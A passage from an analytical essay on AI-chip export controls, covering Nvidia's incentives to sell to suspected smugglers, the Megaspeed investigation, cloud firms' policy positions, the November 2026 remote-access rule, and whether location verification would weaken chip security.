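The real chance is probably well below that. Epoch AI's central assumption is that outsiders have detected about a quarter of all diversion, so even if each detected case brought the seller the maximum penalty, p would be about 25 per cent. Most detected cases bring the chip designer no penalty, because investigators would have to show that it knew about the diversion. Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations* reports that prosecutors have charged 17 defendants in six chip-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration. No American prosecutor has charged Nvidia. Location verification would raise p by exposing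 more diversion and by leaving a record that the seller had been warned.

Congress could also raise the maximum penalty. The *ECRA Penalty Increase Act*, a 2026 bill from Senators Kennedy and Kim, would set it at four times the transaction value, which would halve the break-even chance to 17.5 per cent. A criminal conviction already costs more than a civil penalty, because the offender forfeits the gross proceeds of the sale. A company that lost those proceeds and also paid the current civil maximum would lose three times the transaction value, and the break-even chance would be about 23 per cent.

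A company like Nvidia could lose more from export restrictions than from a fine, because the Commerce Department can revoke licences and bar a violator from exporting. If a penalty on a $1 billion sale also cost the seller $10 billion in profit from other business, the sale would be profitable on average only if the chance of being caught were below 6 per cent. It is uncertain whether officials would ever bar the most important American chip company from exporting, and a company that doubted they would do so would give the threat less weight.

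### What changes when chips are scarce

The calculation so far assumes that the chips would otherwise go unsold. That has rarely been true of Nvidia's best products. Huang said in November 2025 that "cloud GPUs are sold out". On 1 December 2026 Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, said that demand still exceeded supply, according to *Az Nvidia szerint minden a terveknek megfelelően megy* (2026), a report by the Hungarian news site 444.

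A seller loses nothing by refusing a smuggler if an honest buyer is waiting to pay the same price. It earns 0.7V from either customer, but selling to the smuggler also risks a penalty. If a is the chance that another buyer would take the chips at the same price, the seller's expected gain from the suspect order is 0.7V(1 − a) − 2pV, and the break-even chance of a penalty falls to 0.35(1 − a).

| Penalty | Chance of another buyer | The suspect sale pays if the chance of a penalty is below |
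|---|---|---|
| 2V (current civil maximum) | None | 35% |
| 3V (civil maximum plus forfeited proceeds) | None | 23% |
| 4V (proposed by Kennedy and Kim) | None | 17.5% |
| 2V | 90% | 3.5% |
| 2V | Certain | 0% |

A smuggler might offer more than an honest buyer, but most of the black-market premium goes to whoever sells the chips inside China. If Nvidia received an extra 5 per cent, selling to the smuggler would pay only if the chance of a penalty was below 2.5 per cent.

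Scarcity weakens the common charge that Nvidia profits from smuggling, but demand may not stay ahead of supply, and not every chip is scarce, as the unsold H20s showed. By the end of October 2026, Nvidia had promised its suppliers $390 billion, up from $119 billion six months earlier, with $203 billion due in the next financial year. If customers cut their orders while Nvidia still had to meet those commitments, extra buyers would become valuable to it again.

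A company's employees may also have different interests from its shareholders. A regional sales manager, who may be the same person who inspects the customer's site, gets no credit for chips that are sold to a buyer in Texas instead.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company under criminal investigation in the United States, is the best public test of these incentives. Huang and Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, have testified under oath about what Nvidia knew. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and no government has charged it.

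Megaspeed was new when Nvidia approved it. Shilov writes in *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI* that 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud business, created it as an offshore unit in 2023. According to *How did Nvidia omit and deflect on Megaspeed for a year?* in The Business Times, it passed to its current Singaporean owner on 10 November 2023, and Nvidia certified it as an official cloud partner four days later. Huang testified that the vetting covered engineering ability, financing, land and power, and a commitment from Megaspeed's customer, Alibaba. Renting chips to Alibaba was lawful at the time. Several warning signs on BIS's 2025 list describe Megaspeed well, but BIS published the list eighteen months after Nvidia's decision.

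The Business Times puts Megaspeed's imports of Nvidia hardware at around $2 billion, but Senator Elizabeth Warren spoke of more than $4.5 billion at the hearing on 3 December 2026, according to *Šéf Nvidie vypovedal pred americkým senátom takmer tri hodiny* (2026), a report by Slovakia's public broadcaster, STVR. The two figures may cover different periods. Megaspeed was Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia, but even the higher figure is less than a tenth of Nvidia's revenue in the quarter to October 2025.

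Nvidia had warnings about Megaspeed well before it stopped selling to the company. Huang testified that he learned in 2024 that the US government was investigating Megaspeed. In May 2025 the Commerce Department asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. On 17 May Huang said publicly that there was "no evidence" of AI chips being diverted. He has since testified that the investigations he knew of then were largely about Megaspeed, and that Nvidia had found nothing wrong when it visited Megaspeed's Malaysian sites.

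In June 2025 Nvidia put Megaspeed on an internal "no sell" list. Huang said the decision followed a site visit where Nvidia's staff felt that "they did not want us to look at some of the boxes". Nvidia did not disclose this at the time. When reporters asked about Megaspeed that October, Nvidia said it had found no reason to believe products had been diverted and that the US government had not asked it to restrict the customer. In November Huang told Bloomberg Television that Nvidia had repeatedly sampled data centres around the world "and found no diversion".

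Megaspeed continued to receive chips after Nvidia blocked sales to it. In November 2025, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary imported 17,544 Blackwell chips from a company that assembles Nvidia's hardware, as part of shipments worth $787 million. Nvidia says it refuses to approve a sale when a server maker names a blocked customer. Teter indicated in testimony that Nvidia "may not have communicated the sales block" to its assembly partners.

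That month Bloomberg also showed Nvidia some trade records suggesting that Megaspeed had imported tens of thousands more chips than Nvidia had told the government it saw in the data centres. Nvidia then visited separate warehouses and confirmed that some of the boards were there. An official declined to say how many were there or when Megaspeed would use them.

Profit does not explain the November shipments well. Even if Nvidia had received the whole $787 million, which it did not, it would have kept about $550 million while risking a civil penalty of up to $1.6 billion. Huang told investors that same month that cloud GPUs had sold out, so other customers would almost certainly have bought the chips. On these figures, Nvidia took on a legal risk for almost no extra profit, which looks more like a failure of internal control than a calculated decision.

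Nvidia may have had a better reason not to investigate Megaspeed, its largest customer in Southeast Asia, too closely. Through 2025, Nvidia was arguing in Washington for looser controls while the Chip Security Act was before Congress. Admitting that Megaspeed might be diverting chips would have strengthened the case for stricter rules and put lawful sales at risk, including any return to the Chinese market. Those sales were worth far more than Megaspeed's orders. This is an inference from Nvidia's interests, and no public evidence shows that anyone at the company reasoned this way. It is consistent with the October statements, in which Nvidia carefully described what the government had asked for but left out what Nvidia itself had done.

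Huang answered the central charge in *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), which he submitted to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December. He said he believed that Nvidia had sold no restricted chips to customers it suspected of sending them on to China, then or later. He also said that he had not believed Megaspeed was doing so, that Nvidia would cooperate with any inquiry, and that it had created new compliance posts. Warren accused him of lying to the public and investors. He replied that his statements had been truthful, according to Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*.

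Huang's denial addressed only what Nvidia believed, but the regulations also count awareness of a high probability and wilful avoidance of facts as knowledge. He testified that he learned of the "no sell" decision only "sometime later" and could not recall when. But the visiting staff who noticed the boxes and the general counsel who imposed the block both worked for Nvidia, and BIS could attribute what they knew to the company, as it did with Cadence.

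Huang's personal relationship with Alice Huang, then Megaspeed's chief executive, gave him a private interest in a customer under investigation and a source of information about it. After Singapore seized her passport in June 2025, she called him, and he asked Teter what he knew. Teter then asked the head of BIS whether the agency was involved in her detention. Huang says he never gave her confidential information.

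After the block, Nvidia asked for and received explicit permission from BIS before replacing Megaspeed's failed parts under warranty. This shows that Nvidia took the knowledge rule seriously. The request also suggests that it had doubts about where the chips were, though a careful lawyer might have advised asking anyway.

The facts about the chips remain unsettled. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports that Malaysia's prime minister has said there is no evidence that Megaspeed's hardware left the country, and that Megaspeed has hired an American law firm to count its GPUs. But Bloomberg, citing filings with Chinese regulators, has reported that companies linked to Megaspeed and Alice Huang installed smuggled Nvidia chips at a data centre in Shanghai.

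The Justice Department has sent Nvidia subpoenas, some of them months old, but does not regard it as a target, a person familiar with the investigations said in KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026). Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, accused Huang of "willful blindness", a political reproach that is close to the legal test. If investigators establish that Megaspeed's chips went to China, Nvidia's liability for the later shipments will depend on whether the unopened boxes, the government's request for records and Nvidia's own sales block together made it aware of a high probability that the chips were going there.

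## Where do cloud providers and AI developers stand?

Nvidia's customers do not share all of its interests. Large American cloud companies want more chips and may welcome rules that keep chips from other buyers. A neocloud in Malaysia may depend on Chinese tenants whom the same rules would shut out. Most AI developers don't sell chips, and they compete with Chinese laboratories. Several of these companies have taken positions on who may buy or rent AI chips, which is a separate question from whether anyone should track them.

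### Large American cloud companies

In 2025 Microsoft and Amazon supported the GAIN AI Act (Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence), which Nvidia, their supplier, opposed. Senators had put it in a draft of that year's defence bill. To get a licence to export advanced chips, a seller would have had to certify that it had offered them to American customers first, had no backlog of American orders and was not giving foreign buyers better terms, according to Tom's Hardware's *'Doomer science fiction'* (2025).

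Microsoft publicly backed the bill. Officials at Amazon's cloud unit privately told Senate staff that they also supported it, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Ammon News' *Amazon, Microsoft Back Effort to Curb Nvidia's Exports to China*. Meta and Google had taken no position by mid-November 2025, according to Business Recorder's *Amazon, Microsoft back effort to restrict Nvidia’s exports to China, WSJ reports* (2025).

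Supporters said the bill would give cloud operators preferential access to scarce chips for their data centres around the world, according to Outlook Business' *Amazon Joins Microsoft to Push AI Bill*. How much the operators would gain depended on the bill's wording. The September 2025 draft put American buyers ahead of all foreign customers, including those in allied countries, whereas Outlook Business describes a requirement that applied to shipments bound for countries of concern such as China. The broader requirement would have helped Microsoft compete for chips with a European or Malaysian neocloud, while the narrower one would have helped it only against buyers in countries of concern.

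Nvidia replied that its foreign sales did not deprive American customers of anything. That November, however, Huang said cloud GPUs had sold out, which is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's claim. Congress left the bill out of the final package after Nvidia lobbied against it.

The GAIN AI Act placed its duties on chip sellers and would not have required anyone to track a chip. Support for it is therefore weak evidence of how Microsoft or Amazon would view location checks in their own data centres.

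Oracle, another large American cloud company, fought the AI diffusion rule, which would have restricted its expansion. The rule, issued by the Biden administration in January 2025, would have required licences for AI chip exports worldwide, with easier terms for 18 favoured countries. Even companies with the broadest approval would have faced limits on where they could place their computing power, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule*. Ken Glueck, an Oracle executive vice-president, argued on the company's blog that the draft would hand most of the world market to Chinese competitors. Oracle also had Chinese business to protect. *Безоблачно*, an article on the Russian trade site ServerNews, cites press reports that Oracle had rented advanced Nvidia chips to ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce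 the rule.

Google designs its own AI chips and runs them in its own data centres. Two people with direct knowledge told Reuters in 2025 that Google already tracks the location of those chips, and of others in its network, for security purposes. Google did not comment. If the two people are right, a company can track chips that it owns on a network that it controls. Nvidia would have to track chips in other companies' buildings, where an operator might be trying to deceive it. But the Chip Security Act might cost cloud companies that keep good records very little, if the Commerce Department accepts their signed statements.

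### AI developers

Developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta buy or rent very large numbers of chips. Keeping chips out of China holds back their Chinese competitors and may leave more for American buyers while chips are scarce. A developer can therefore profit from export controls even if it sincerely believes the national-security case for them.

Anthropic has called for tighter controls. The Wall Street Journal listed it among the GAIN AI Act's supporters. In January 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said shipping chips like the H200 to China would be "a big mistake" and compared it to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", according to The Business Times' *US House panel advances bill to give Congress authority*. But the company declined to comment on the AI Overwatch Act, which would have let Congress block such sales. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, had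 endorsed an online post accusing Amodei of hiring former Biden staff to promote the bill.

In March 2025 Anthropic also urged the White House to require high-risk countries to agree to anti-smuggling measures before hosting data centres with more than 50,000 American chips. In its own proposals to the White House that month, OpenAI put more weight on selling American AI abroad. It wanted to keep a tiered system of export controls but admit more countries to the top tier, while still excluding China.

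None of these is a position on location verification. A developer that wants fewer chips in China has a reason to support location checks. But it also trains its models on machines that would be subject to those checks, so it has a reason to ask whether they could leak data or interrupt a training run.

### Why a chip's location does not reveal its user

Trading Center's *Azioni Nvidia, controlli obbligatori per i neocloud esteri* points out that a server's user can change without the server moving, so a location check would not detect the change.

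Ping-based verification cannot show how far a customer is from the chip, because the customer's instructions reach the chip through the data centre's own network, separately from the signals being timed. Attestation does not solve this problem either, because it proves which chip is responding and in what state, but not whose account submitted the work.

The operator has better evidence of who uses the chips, such as contracts, payment records and login details. But it may know only its direct customer, which could be a reseller or a newly formed company in Singapore with a parent in Shenzhen. Identifying the actual user requires tracing ownership and resale, much as exporters already have to do with physical goods.

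### Making cloud companies identify their customers

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring American companies that rent out computing infrastructure, and their foreign resellers, to verify the identity of every foreign customer. They would also have had to report when a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks.

Cloud companies and their trade groups objected to the proposed rule's cost and effect on privacy, and warned that foreign customers would move to providers outside the United States. Chip makers similarly argue that tracking would drive buyers away. The cloud companies' warning had some merit, because the rule would have applied to Amazon but not to an independent Malaysian neocloud renting out the same Nvidia chips. The Biden administration left office without finalizing the rule.

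Export law barely touched cloud rental, and cloud companies had built their compliance systems around that freedom for nearly twenty years, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). BIS narrowed that freedom in steps. In May 2025 it warned suppliers to treat a cloud company's training of AI models for Chinese firms as a red flag, because the models might serve weapons programmes or military intelligence. In January 2026 it set terms for selling H200s to China that required buyers to screen their own customers to prevent unauthorised remote access.

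The Remote Access Security Act would let the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) require licences and impose penalties for remote access to controlled goods, as it does for exports. The House passed the bill 369 to 22 on 12 January 2026, but the Senate has not.

Nvidia said in July 2026 that the proposal could have "a material impact on our business", according to The Standard. According to a CNBC report summarised in Mint's *Nvidia flags legal risks for chip buyers*, Nvidia also told buyers that the law could expose them and Nvidia to legal action, and indicated that it would not sell to customers who rented more than half of their GPUs to Chinese companies. A neocloud could still rent up to half of its GPUs to Chinese companies under that limit.

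BIS may now get the authority through the AI Overwatch Act instead. The White House added provisions on overseas data centres to that bill, according to The Korea Times. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that David McCormick, a Republican who also sponsors the Senate's Remote Access Security Act, backs the bill's language on remote access.

### The November 2026 rule

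BIS released a rule on remote access on 16 November 2026 without waiting for Congress, and the rule took effect on 19 November. The announcement credits the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with writing and directing the rule, which WilmerHale takes as a sign that the government was divided over it.

One of the rule's two separate licence requirements is the worldwide control on renting computing power to Chinese companies. It applies when a supplier knows that its chips are going to a foreign data centre whose rentals to restricted companies exceed the threshold. The restricted companies are those of 22 countries, including China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba, and their foreign subsidiaries, according to Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026).

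BIS set the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance". A chip's score is its speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it processes. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which gives a score of about 15,800. The threshold is therefore about 760 H100s, close to the figure of 750 in Investing News Network's *Nvidia Pauses Advanced Chip Orders in Southeast Asia* (2026). For a Blackwell with two and a half times that score, the threshold would be about 300 chips. The abandoned diffusion rule would have let companies order more than twice as much computing power without a licence, according to WilmerHale.

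Suppose a Malaysian data centre with 5,000 H100s rents 500 of them to a company in Shenzhen, which is below the licensing threshold. Renting another 500 to the Singaporean subsidiary of a Beijing company would bring the total above the threshold, because BIS adds up the access of all the restricted companies at a site. The operator would then need a licence for these rentals, even if no GPU moved. BIS also counts separate data centres together if they share work or resources.

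BIS treats a change from a permitted use to a prohibited one as a new transfer (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026), so the rule, unlike the Chip Security Act, can apply to chips that have sat in the same data centre for years. Operators that already served restricted companies above the threshold have 90 days, until about 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

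It is a red flag if an operator refuses to tell a supplier about its customers. A licence may also be needed if a permitted customer uses the chips to train or supply models for restricted companies, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). So an American start-up in the Malaysian data centre could create a problem for the operator by building a model for a client in Shanghai.

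The rule exempts systems that only rank, filter or suggest content or products, provided that the supplier reports the arrangement to BIS. A Chinese video company could rent chips to choose which clips to show its users, but not to train a chatbot. Neither the chips' location nor the customer's name would show which it was doing, so the exemption relies on the company's word unless someone can examine what the chips are running.

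The other licence requirement covers advanced chips sent to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, whatever their use. It does not apply if the recipient is based in the United States or has an American parent, as long as the supplier files monthly reports. This gives American cloud companies an advantage over local competitors in those countries. But these companies are not exempt from the worldwide control, so Microsoft could receive chips in Malaysia without a licence and still need one to rent 1,000 H100s to ByteDance.

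BIS's legal authority for parts of the rule is uncertain. WilmerHale notes that the agency had lobbied for the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a new law to regulate cloud rental. BIS now claims that its October 2023 rule already restricted some of this business. That rule barred exports to third countries "for an entity" based in China, and BIS reads those words to include renting, which surprised companies that had relied on its earlier advice, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

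According to WilmerHale, BIS applies the older restriction when a Chinese company is the only user of a data centre's computing power or takes more than half of it. Megaspeed's plan to rent chips to Alibaba looked lawful under BIS's published advice, but the chips may have needed a licence all along if Alibaba used most of a site's capacity.

Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony* reports that on 30 November, the day before Huang's first congressional interview, Nvidia said it was applying the new rules worldwide and would support a law giving them a statutory basis. In July it had warned investors about a proposal to give BIS much the same power. By late November Nvidia had to comply anyway, and a clear law would reduce the legal uncertainty and bind its competitors too, so its change of position doesn't mean that the July warning was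 wrong.

### Foreign neoclouds

Foreign neoclouds face some of the largest immediate costs. In late November Nvidia told manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to a Financial Times report carried by CNA as *Nvidia halts chip shipments to Southeast Asia*. Investing News Network, citing one of the newspaper's sources, reports that the halt is a stopgap until the government clarifies how to get licences, and that American-owned operators appear to be exempt.

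The rule has affected Aolani, a Singaporean neocloud that planned to lease computing power to ByteDance. Some bankers have stopped issuing about $500 million of credit for the project, and ByteDance may drop the deal. Aolani did not comment. An executive at another cloud provider complained that nobody knew how to apply for a licence while the 90 days were running out, and described "sheer chaos in the region". The executive's complaint was about how the government introduced the rule, not about location tracking.

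The Financial Times also reports that Nvidia booked $104 billion of revenue through its Singapore subsidiary in 2025. That figure is a poor measure of Nvidia's sales to the neoclouds, because the subsidiary also records some sales from Taiwan and China.

By July 2026 Nvidia had already removed more than half of its approved buyers in Asia after stricter checks, though they could change their practices and reapply, according to another Financial Times report, summarised in finanzen.at's *Exportstreit trifft NVIDIA* (2026). Stricter checks could help neoclouds with few or no Chinese tenants if they pass, since they would have fewer competitors for the same chips. Neoclouds that built their business around Chinese demand stand to lose from such checks, even if they have never diverted a chip.

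Megaspeed has said only that its business is "legitimate and lawful" and that outside lawyers are conducting an internal investigation, according to NPR's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026).

### Server makers and distributors

Server makers and distributors earn money when machines ship, so a delay costs them sales even if the customer eventually gets approval. Like Nvidia, they also risk penalties if they sell to buyers they know are diverting chips. Dell and Supermicro had to tell buyers in Southeast Asia that Nvidia would not let their orders ship. Neither company commented on the halt.

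International Computer Concepts, a distributor from Northbrook, Illinois, set up a regional hub in Malaysia after finding customers there. Its vice-president for global sales, Richard Rudometkin, spoke to the trade magazine CRN on the day of Nvidia's announcement (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). He said that honest customers who had already passed screening and background checks now faced "an entirely new layer of compliance", and worried that the rules could end up "vilifying an entire region". Buying from an American distributor does not exempt those customers from the new licence requirement, because the exemption depends on who receives or uses the chips.

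Rudometkin gave no figure for the cost and said it was too early to tell whether business would suffer. He supported safeguards that would screen out bad buyers and had no objection to Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia's free tracking software. He said his company would promise to install it if that helped its customers get approval. For this distributor, at least, the burden was the time that licensing takes, and tracking was acceptable if it shortened that time.

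## Would tracking make chips less secure?

Rudometkin was content to install tracking software, but in 2025 Nvidia warned that controls inside the chips would help attackers. David Reber Jr., its chief security officer, made the argument in an August post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. He had been a US government cybersecurity official, according to MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025). Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* notes that Nvidia published the post in English and Chinese shortly after Chinese regulators summoned the company. Reber therefore had to persuade Americans not to demand such controls and Chinese customers that none existed.

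Reber objected to kill switches and to built-in controls that could disable a GPU without the user's knowledge and consent. His post does not mention the Chip Security Act or location checks. Tom's Hardware described it as a plea against hardware-level tracking too, which may well have been Nvidia's view but goes beyond what Reber wrote.

Luke O'Grady of the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, a Washington policy group, applied the argument directly to the bill in 2025.

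### The argument, premise by premise

Both writers assume that any function outside the owner's control gives attackers another target. Reber cites "defense in depth", the practice of layering safeguards so that no single flaw can bring down a system. Anyone who gained control of a kill switch could bypass those safeguards. He compares a chip with such a switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake.

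Opponents of tracking add that one flaw would affect many machines. O'Grady points out that companies sell the same chips in the United States and allied countries, so an attacker who learned to exploit the tracking function could use it against government, military and infrastructure systems there. Older chips might still have the flaw after newer designs fixed it, and security teams already struggle with products that manufacturers no longer support.

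The location data would also be worth stealing. In *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage* (2025), Joseph Hoefer warns that a tracking system could do more to reveal the locations of sensitive sites than to protect them.

O'Grady finally argues that a location function could become a way to disrupt or disable chips. This is partly a technical claim, that an attacker could get in through the tracking code, and partly a prediction about the law. He notes that the Senate bill ordered a study of ways to modify illicitly acquired chips, and that researchers had already proposed suitable mechanisms. In January 2024 the research organisation RAND described chips that would do a set amount of processing under each licence and then need a new one, and others that could communicate only with an approved set of chips.

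Every function added to a chip gives attackers more to target. Reber mentions Spectre and Meltdown, processor flaws that researchers disclosed in 2018. Those flaws came from features designed to make processors faster, which no government had asked for. A tracking function would also add some risk, but how much depends on what it can do, how much code it needs and whether the owner can remove it.

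The warning about shared flaws is stronger, because a design used on millions of chips can fail on all of them at once. Reber lists medical scanners, air-traffic radar, self-driving cars, casino machines and game consoles among the devices that use Nvidia GPUs, but the June 2026 text of the bill covers only data-centre products sent abroad. Chips sold domestically could still have the same flaw if Nvidia put the same firmware on everything it sold, which the bill would neither require nor prevent.

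### The Clipper chip

Reber and O'Grady both rely on the precedent of the Clipper chip, which the US government introduced in 1993. The National Security Agency had developed the chip to encrypt calls and data. Officials wanted to offer the public strong encryption that the police could still get past, so they used key escrow, in which the government keeps the means to unlock a user's messages.

Blaze's *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* explains how key escrow worked. The two devices in a conversation shared a session key, a secret number used to encrypt only that conversation. At the start, the sending device also transmitted a copy of the session key, encrypted with another key that the government knew. A government wiretapper could decrypt the copy and read everything that followed, however strong the cipher was.

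The copy travelled in a block of data called the Law Enforcement Access Field. According to an AT&T researcher quoted by Metzger (1994) on the Cypherpunks mailing list, the field held a 32-bit number identifying the chip, the 80-bit session key encrypted with that chip's own secret key, and a 16-bit checksum. All three were encrypted together with a key shared by the whole family of chips. The receiving chip used the checksum to test whether the field belonged to the conversation.

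Matt Blaze, then at AT&T Bell Laboratories, showed in *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* (1994) that this test was too easy to pass. A 16-bit checksum has 65,536 possible values, so about one in 65,536 random blocks of data will pass. Blaze programmed a device to try blocks until it found one that passed, and sent it in place of the genuine field. The receiving chip accepted it and the conversation went ahead encrypted, but police who unlocked the field would have found no usable key.

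Blaze had tested a prototype of a related card for encrypting stored data and email. An AT&T spokesman said that a Clipper telephone did not give its user the same access to the field. NIST (1994), the federal standards agency, replied that the technology had met its basic objective of providing secure communications that police could still tap with lawful authority. That was generous, since Blaze had shown that users of at least one version could keep the police out.

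Blaze had found a way for users to escape surveillance, not a way for strangers to listen to their calls. O'Grady is wrong to write that the flaw "allowed unauthorized access through this very backdoor". Reber writes that malicious parties could tamper with the software, which is vague enough to leave the same impression.

The flaw was only one of several reasons Clipper failed. Private buyers did not have to adopt it, and they could already get encryption to which the government held no key. The cipher was classified, so outside experts could not examine it freely. Industry executives feared that a federal standard would be the first step towards making the technology compulsory, or towards requiring it in exported devices. Blaze's discovery then weakened the government's reason for wanting the chip, because the people the government most wanted to overhear could evade eavesdropping. Only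 one commercial telephone ever included Clipper, according to O'Grady, and the plan was over by 1996.

### Message contents and chip locations

Clipper was built to expose what people said, and anyone who stole the government's keys could have decrypted private conversations. A ping-based location check produces a signed message identifying the chip and a measurement of how long the reply took. Someone who stole those results would learn where certain chips were to within about 50 miles, by the estimate in *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill from the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the political arm of an American AI-safety nonprofit.

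The Action Fund lists three differences between location checks and Clipper. A location check could arrive as a software update, while Clipper needed new hardware in each device. Location software would not have access to what a chip was computing, while Clipper gave access to content. Companies would run the location checks themselves and report only problems, while the government designed Clipper in secret.

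The difference in content is decisive for anyone worried about wiretapping. The Action Fund overstates the difference in company control, because the Commerce Department could demand the data for its register of exported chips. Even if companies held the raw data, they could not promise customers that the government would never see it.

Clipper was also milder in that a private buyer who distrusted it could choose another American product, whereas the Chip Security Act would apply to every covered AI chip that an American company exports.

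In a location check, a flaw like the one Blaze found might let a smuggler make a chip in Shenzhen appear to be in Johor, but it would not harm an honest data centre. Clipper is therefore better evidence that a determined owner may defeat a government's mechanism than that the mechanism will put everyone else at risk. It is more useful as a reason to publish the design of any location check before requiring it, since one outside researcher with a prototype found a basic mistake in Clipper's partly classified design.

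### What current chips already do

Supporters of the bill argue that chips already contain the most sensitive component of a location check. James Petrie, a computing security specialist at the Future of Life Institute, told Transformer that, according to Nvidia's own documentation, its processors contain the key that a location check would need. The chips use that key to sign attestation messages.

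Fleet Intelligence uses the same ability. According to Nvidia, a program on the customer's machine collects measurements from the GPU, which are signed using certificates on the device. A remote Nvidia service then compares them with the expected values and returns a pass or a fail. The check runs daily or on demand and is meant to show that nobody has altered the GPU's firmware or settings.

A location check could use this existing secret, so the hardware would not need a new one. The check would still need new code to handle requests and replies. Fleet Intelligence supports attestation only on Blackwell and newer chips. It can monitor the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, but without attestation. However, researchers have demonstrated a location check on H100s by other means.

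The location check would also take less control from the owner than the security objection implies. It must stop one chip from being passed off as another, which the signing key already does, but it doesn't have to force the owner to respond. An operator could block the signal or delete the software, and the GPUs would keep working. The consequence would be a question from the seller or a visit from BIS. The objection is strongest against a design that slows the chip or shuts it down when the owner doesn't respond.

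The Action Fund exaggerates when it says the Act "explicitly forbids" kill switches. The June text simply does not require them, but that is enough to rebut the charge that the Act itself would force companies to install one.

Customers can also inspect some of the software. Nvidia has published the source code of the Fleet Intelligence agent, the program that runs on the customer's machine, and lets customers save sample output locally to see what it would send. Nvidia said in December 2025 that the agent can read the GPU's condition but "cannot modify GPU configurations or underlying operations". Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, concludes that Nvidia could see a chip in a forbidden region but could not switch it off.

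Open-sourcing the agent makes it much harder to hide a function in its code, but a customer who reads that code still has to trust the GPU's firmware and the Nvidia service that receives the data.

In his own post, Reber allowed for such software, writing that "optional software features, controlled by the user, are not hardware backdoors". The Action Fund quotes the sentence in support of location checks but leaves out the word "optional", and a legally required check would not be optional. Nvidia has since weakened the same distinction by making Fleet Intelligence compulsory for some foreign cloud companies. The agent is still software that only reads data, and Nvidia has to defend it on those limits more than on consent.

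### The risks that remain

Reporting software does create new weaknesses. According to Nvidia's release notes, version 1.3.0 of the Fleet Intelligence agent included a fix to prevent SQL injection, an attack that hides database commands in what should be ordinary input. This is a familiar type of mistake that a software release can correct, but customers had the flawed code only because they had installed a monitoring tool.

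Installing or upgrading the agent also requires a good deal of trust, because Nvidia instructs administrators to run the commands as "root", the account with full control of a machine. An attacker who slipped a malicious version into that process could take over the server, even though the genuine agent only reads data. Nvidia publishes checksums so that customers can confirm a download matches the official release, but these would not help if the attacker had corrupted the release itself.

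A firmware update would be a more serious matter, because firmware runs beneath the operating system, where the customer's security tools can detect less. Supporters disagree on whether a location check needs one. The Action Fund speaks of a software update, while researchers at Grunewald's institute, according to Transformer, assume a firmware update. GPUs already receive firmware updates from their maker, but a legal duty would add code to the firmware and could also take away the owner's freedom to refuse or delay an update. If a mandatory update were faulty, or if someone had stolen the key that Nvidia uses to sign its firmware, careful customers would be no safer than others.

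The fleet data is sensitive too. Fleet Intelligence gathers power use, temperature, errors, network activity and how busy each GPU is, and sends them to a portal that Nvidia hosts. The Action Fund argues that operators already accept monitoring far more intrusive than a location check, and concedes that power patterns could reveal when a company is training a model. But adding locations would make the data more useful to a spy, who could then see where the large clusters are and which are busy.

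Fleet Intelligence covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs by the end of November 2026, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that Nvidia does not automatically receive location data from every customer using the software. A location check on its own could store much less data than Fleet Intelligence does, perhaps only the chip's identity, the date and whether the chip passed.

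Hoefer's worry about secret sites applies mainly to allied governments and to American facilities abroad, because the bill exempts chips in the United States. Some of those sites are air-gapped, or cut off from outside networks, so their chips could not answer a ping. The bill would let these sites use inspections or signed statements instead if Commerce agreed. Someone would still have to keep a list of their chips, but sellers already keep delivery records.

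The bill's history gives some support to O'Grady's prediction that the law will later require more. MeriTalk's *Sen. Cotton Introduces Bill to Safeguard Advanced AI Chips* reported in May 2025 that the original version had two departments decide every year for three years whether to require new mechanisms. The U.S. House amendment of June 2026 is narrower, but its list of methods to assess includes any that Commerce considers appropriate for preventing "unauthorized use". A future secretary could take that to include expiring licences. The amendment also directs the secretary to put confidentiality and cybersecurity risks first when designing later requirements, which would make a kill switch hard, though not impossible, to justify.

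Foster's plan for a stricter law in 2027 makes the prediction more plausible. Opponents of Clipper also feared that a limited scheme would grow, but it collapsed before anyone could find out whether they were right. The risk of expansion is a good reason to want a clear prohibition in the Chip Security Act, but a weaker one for rejecting location checks that cannot disable anything.

### Four designs in order of added risk

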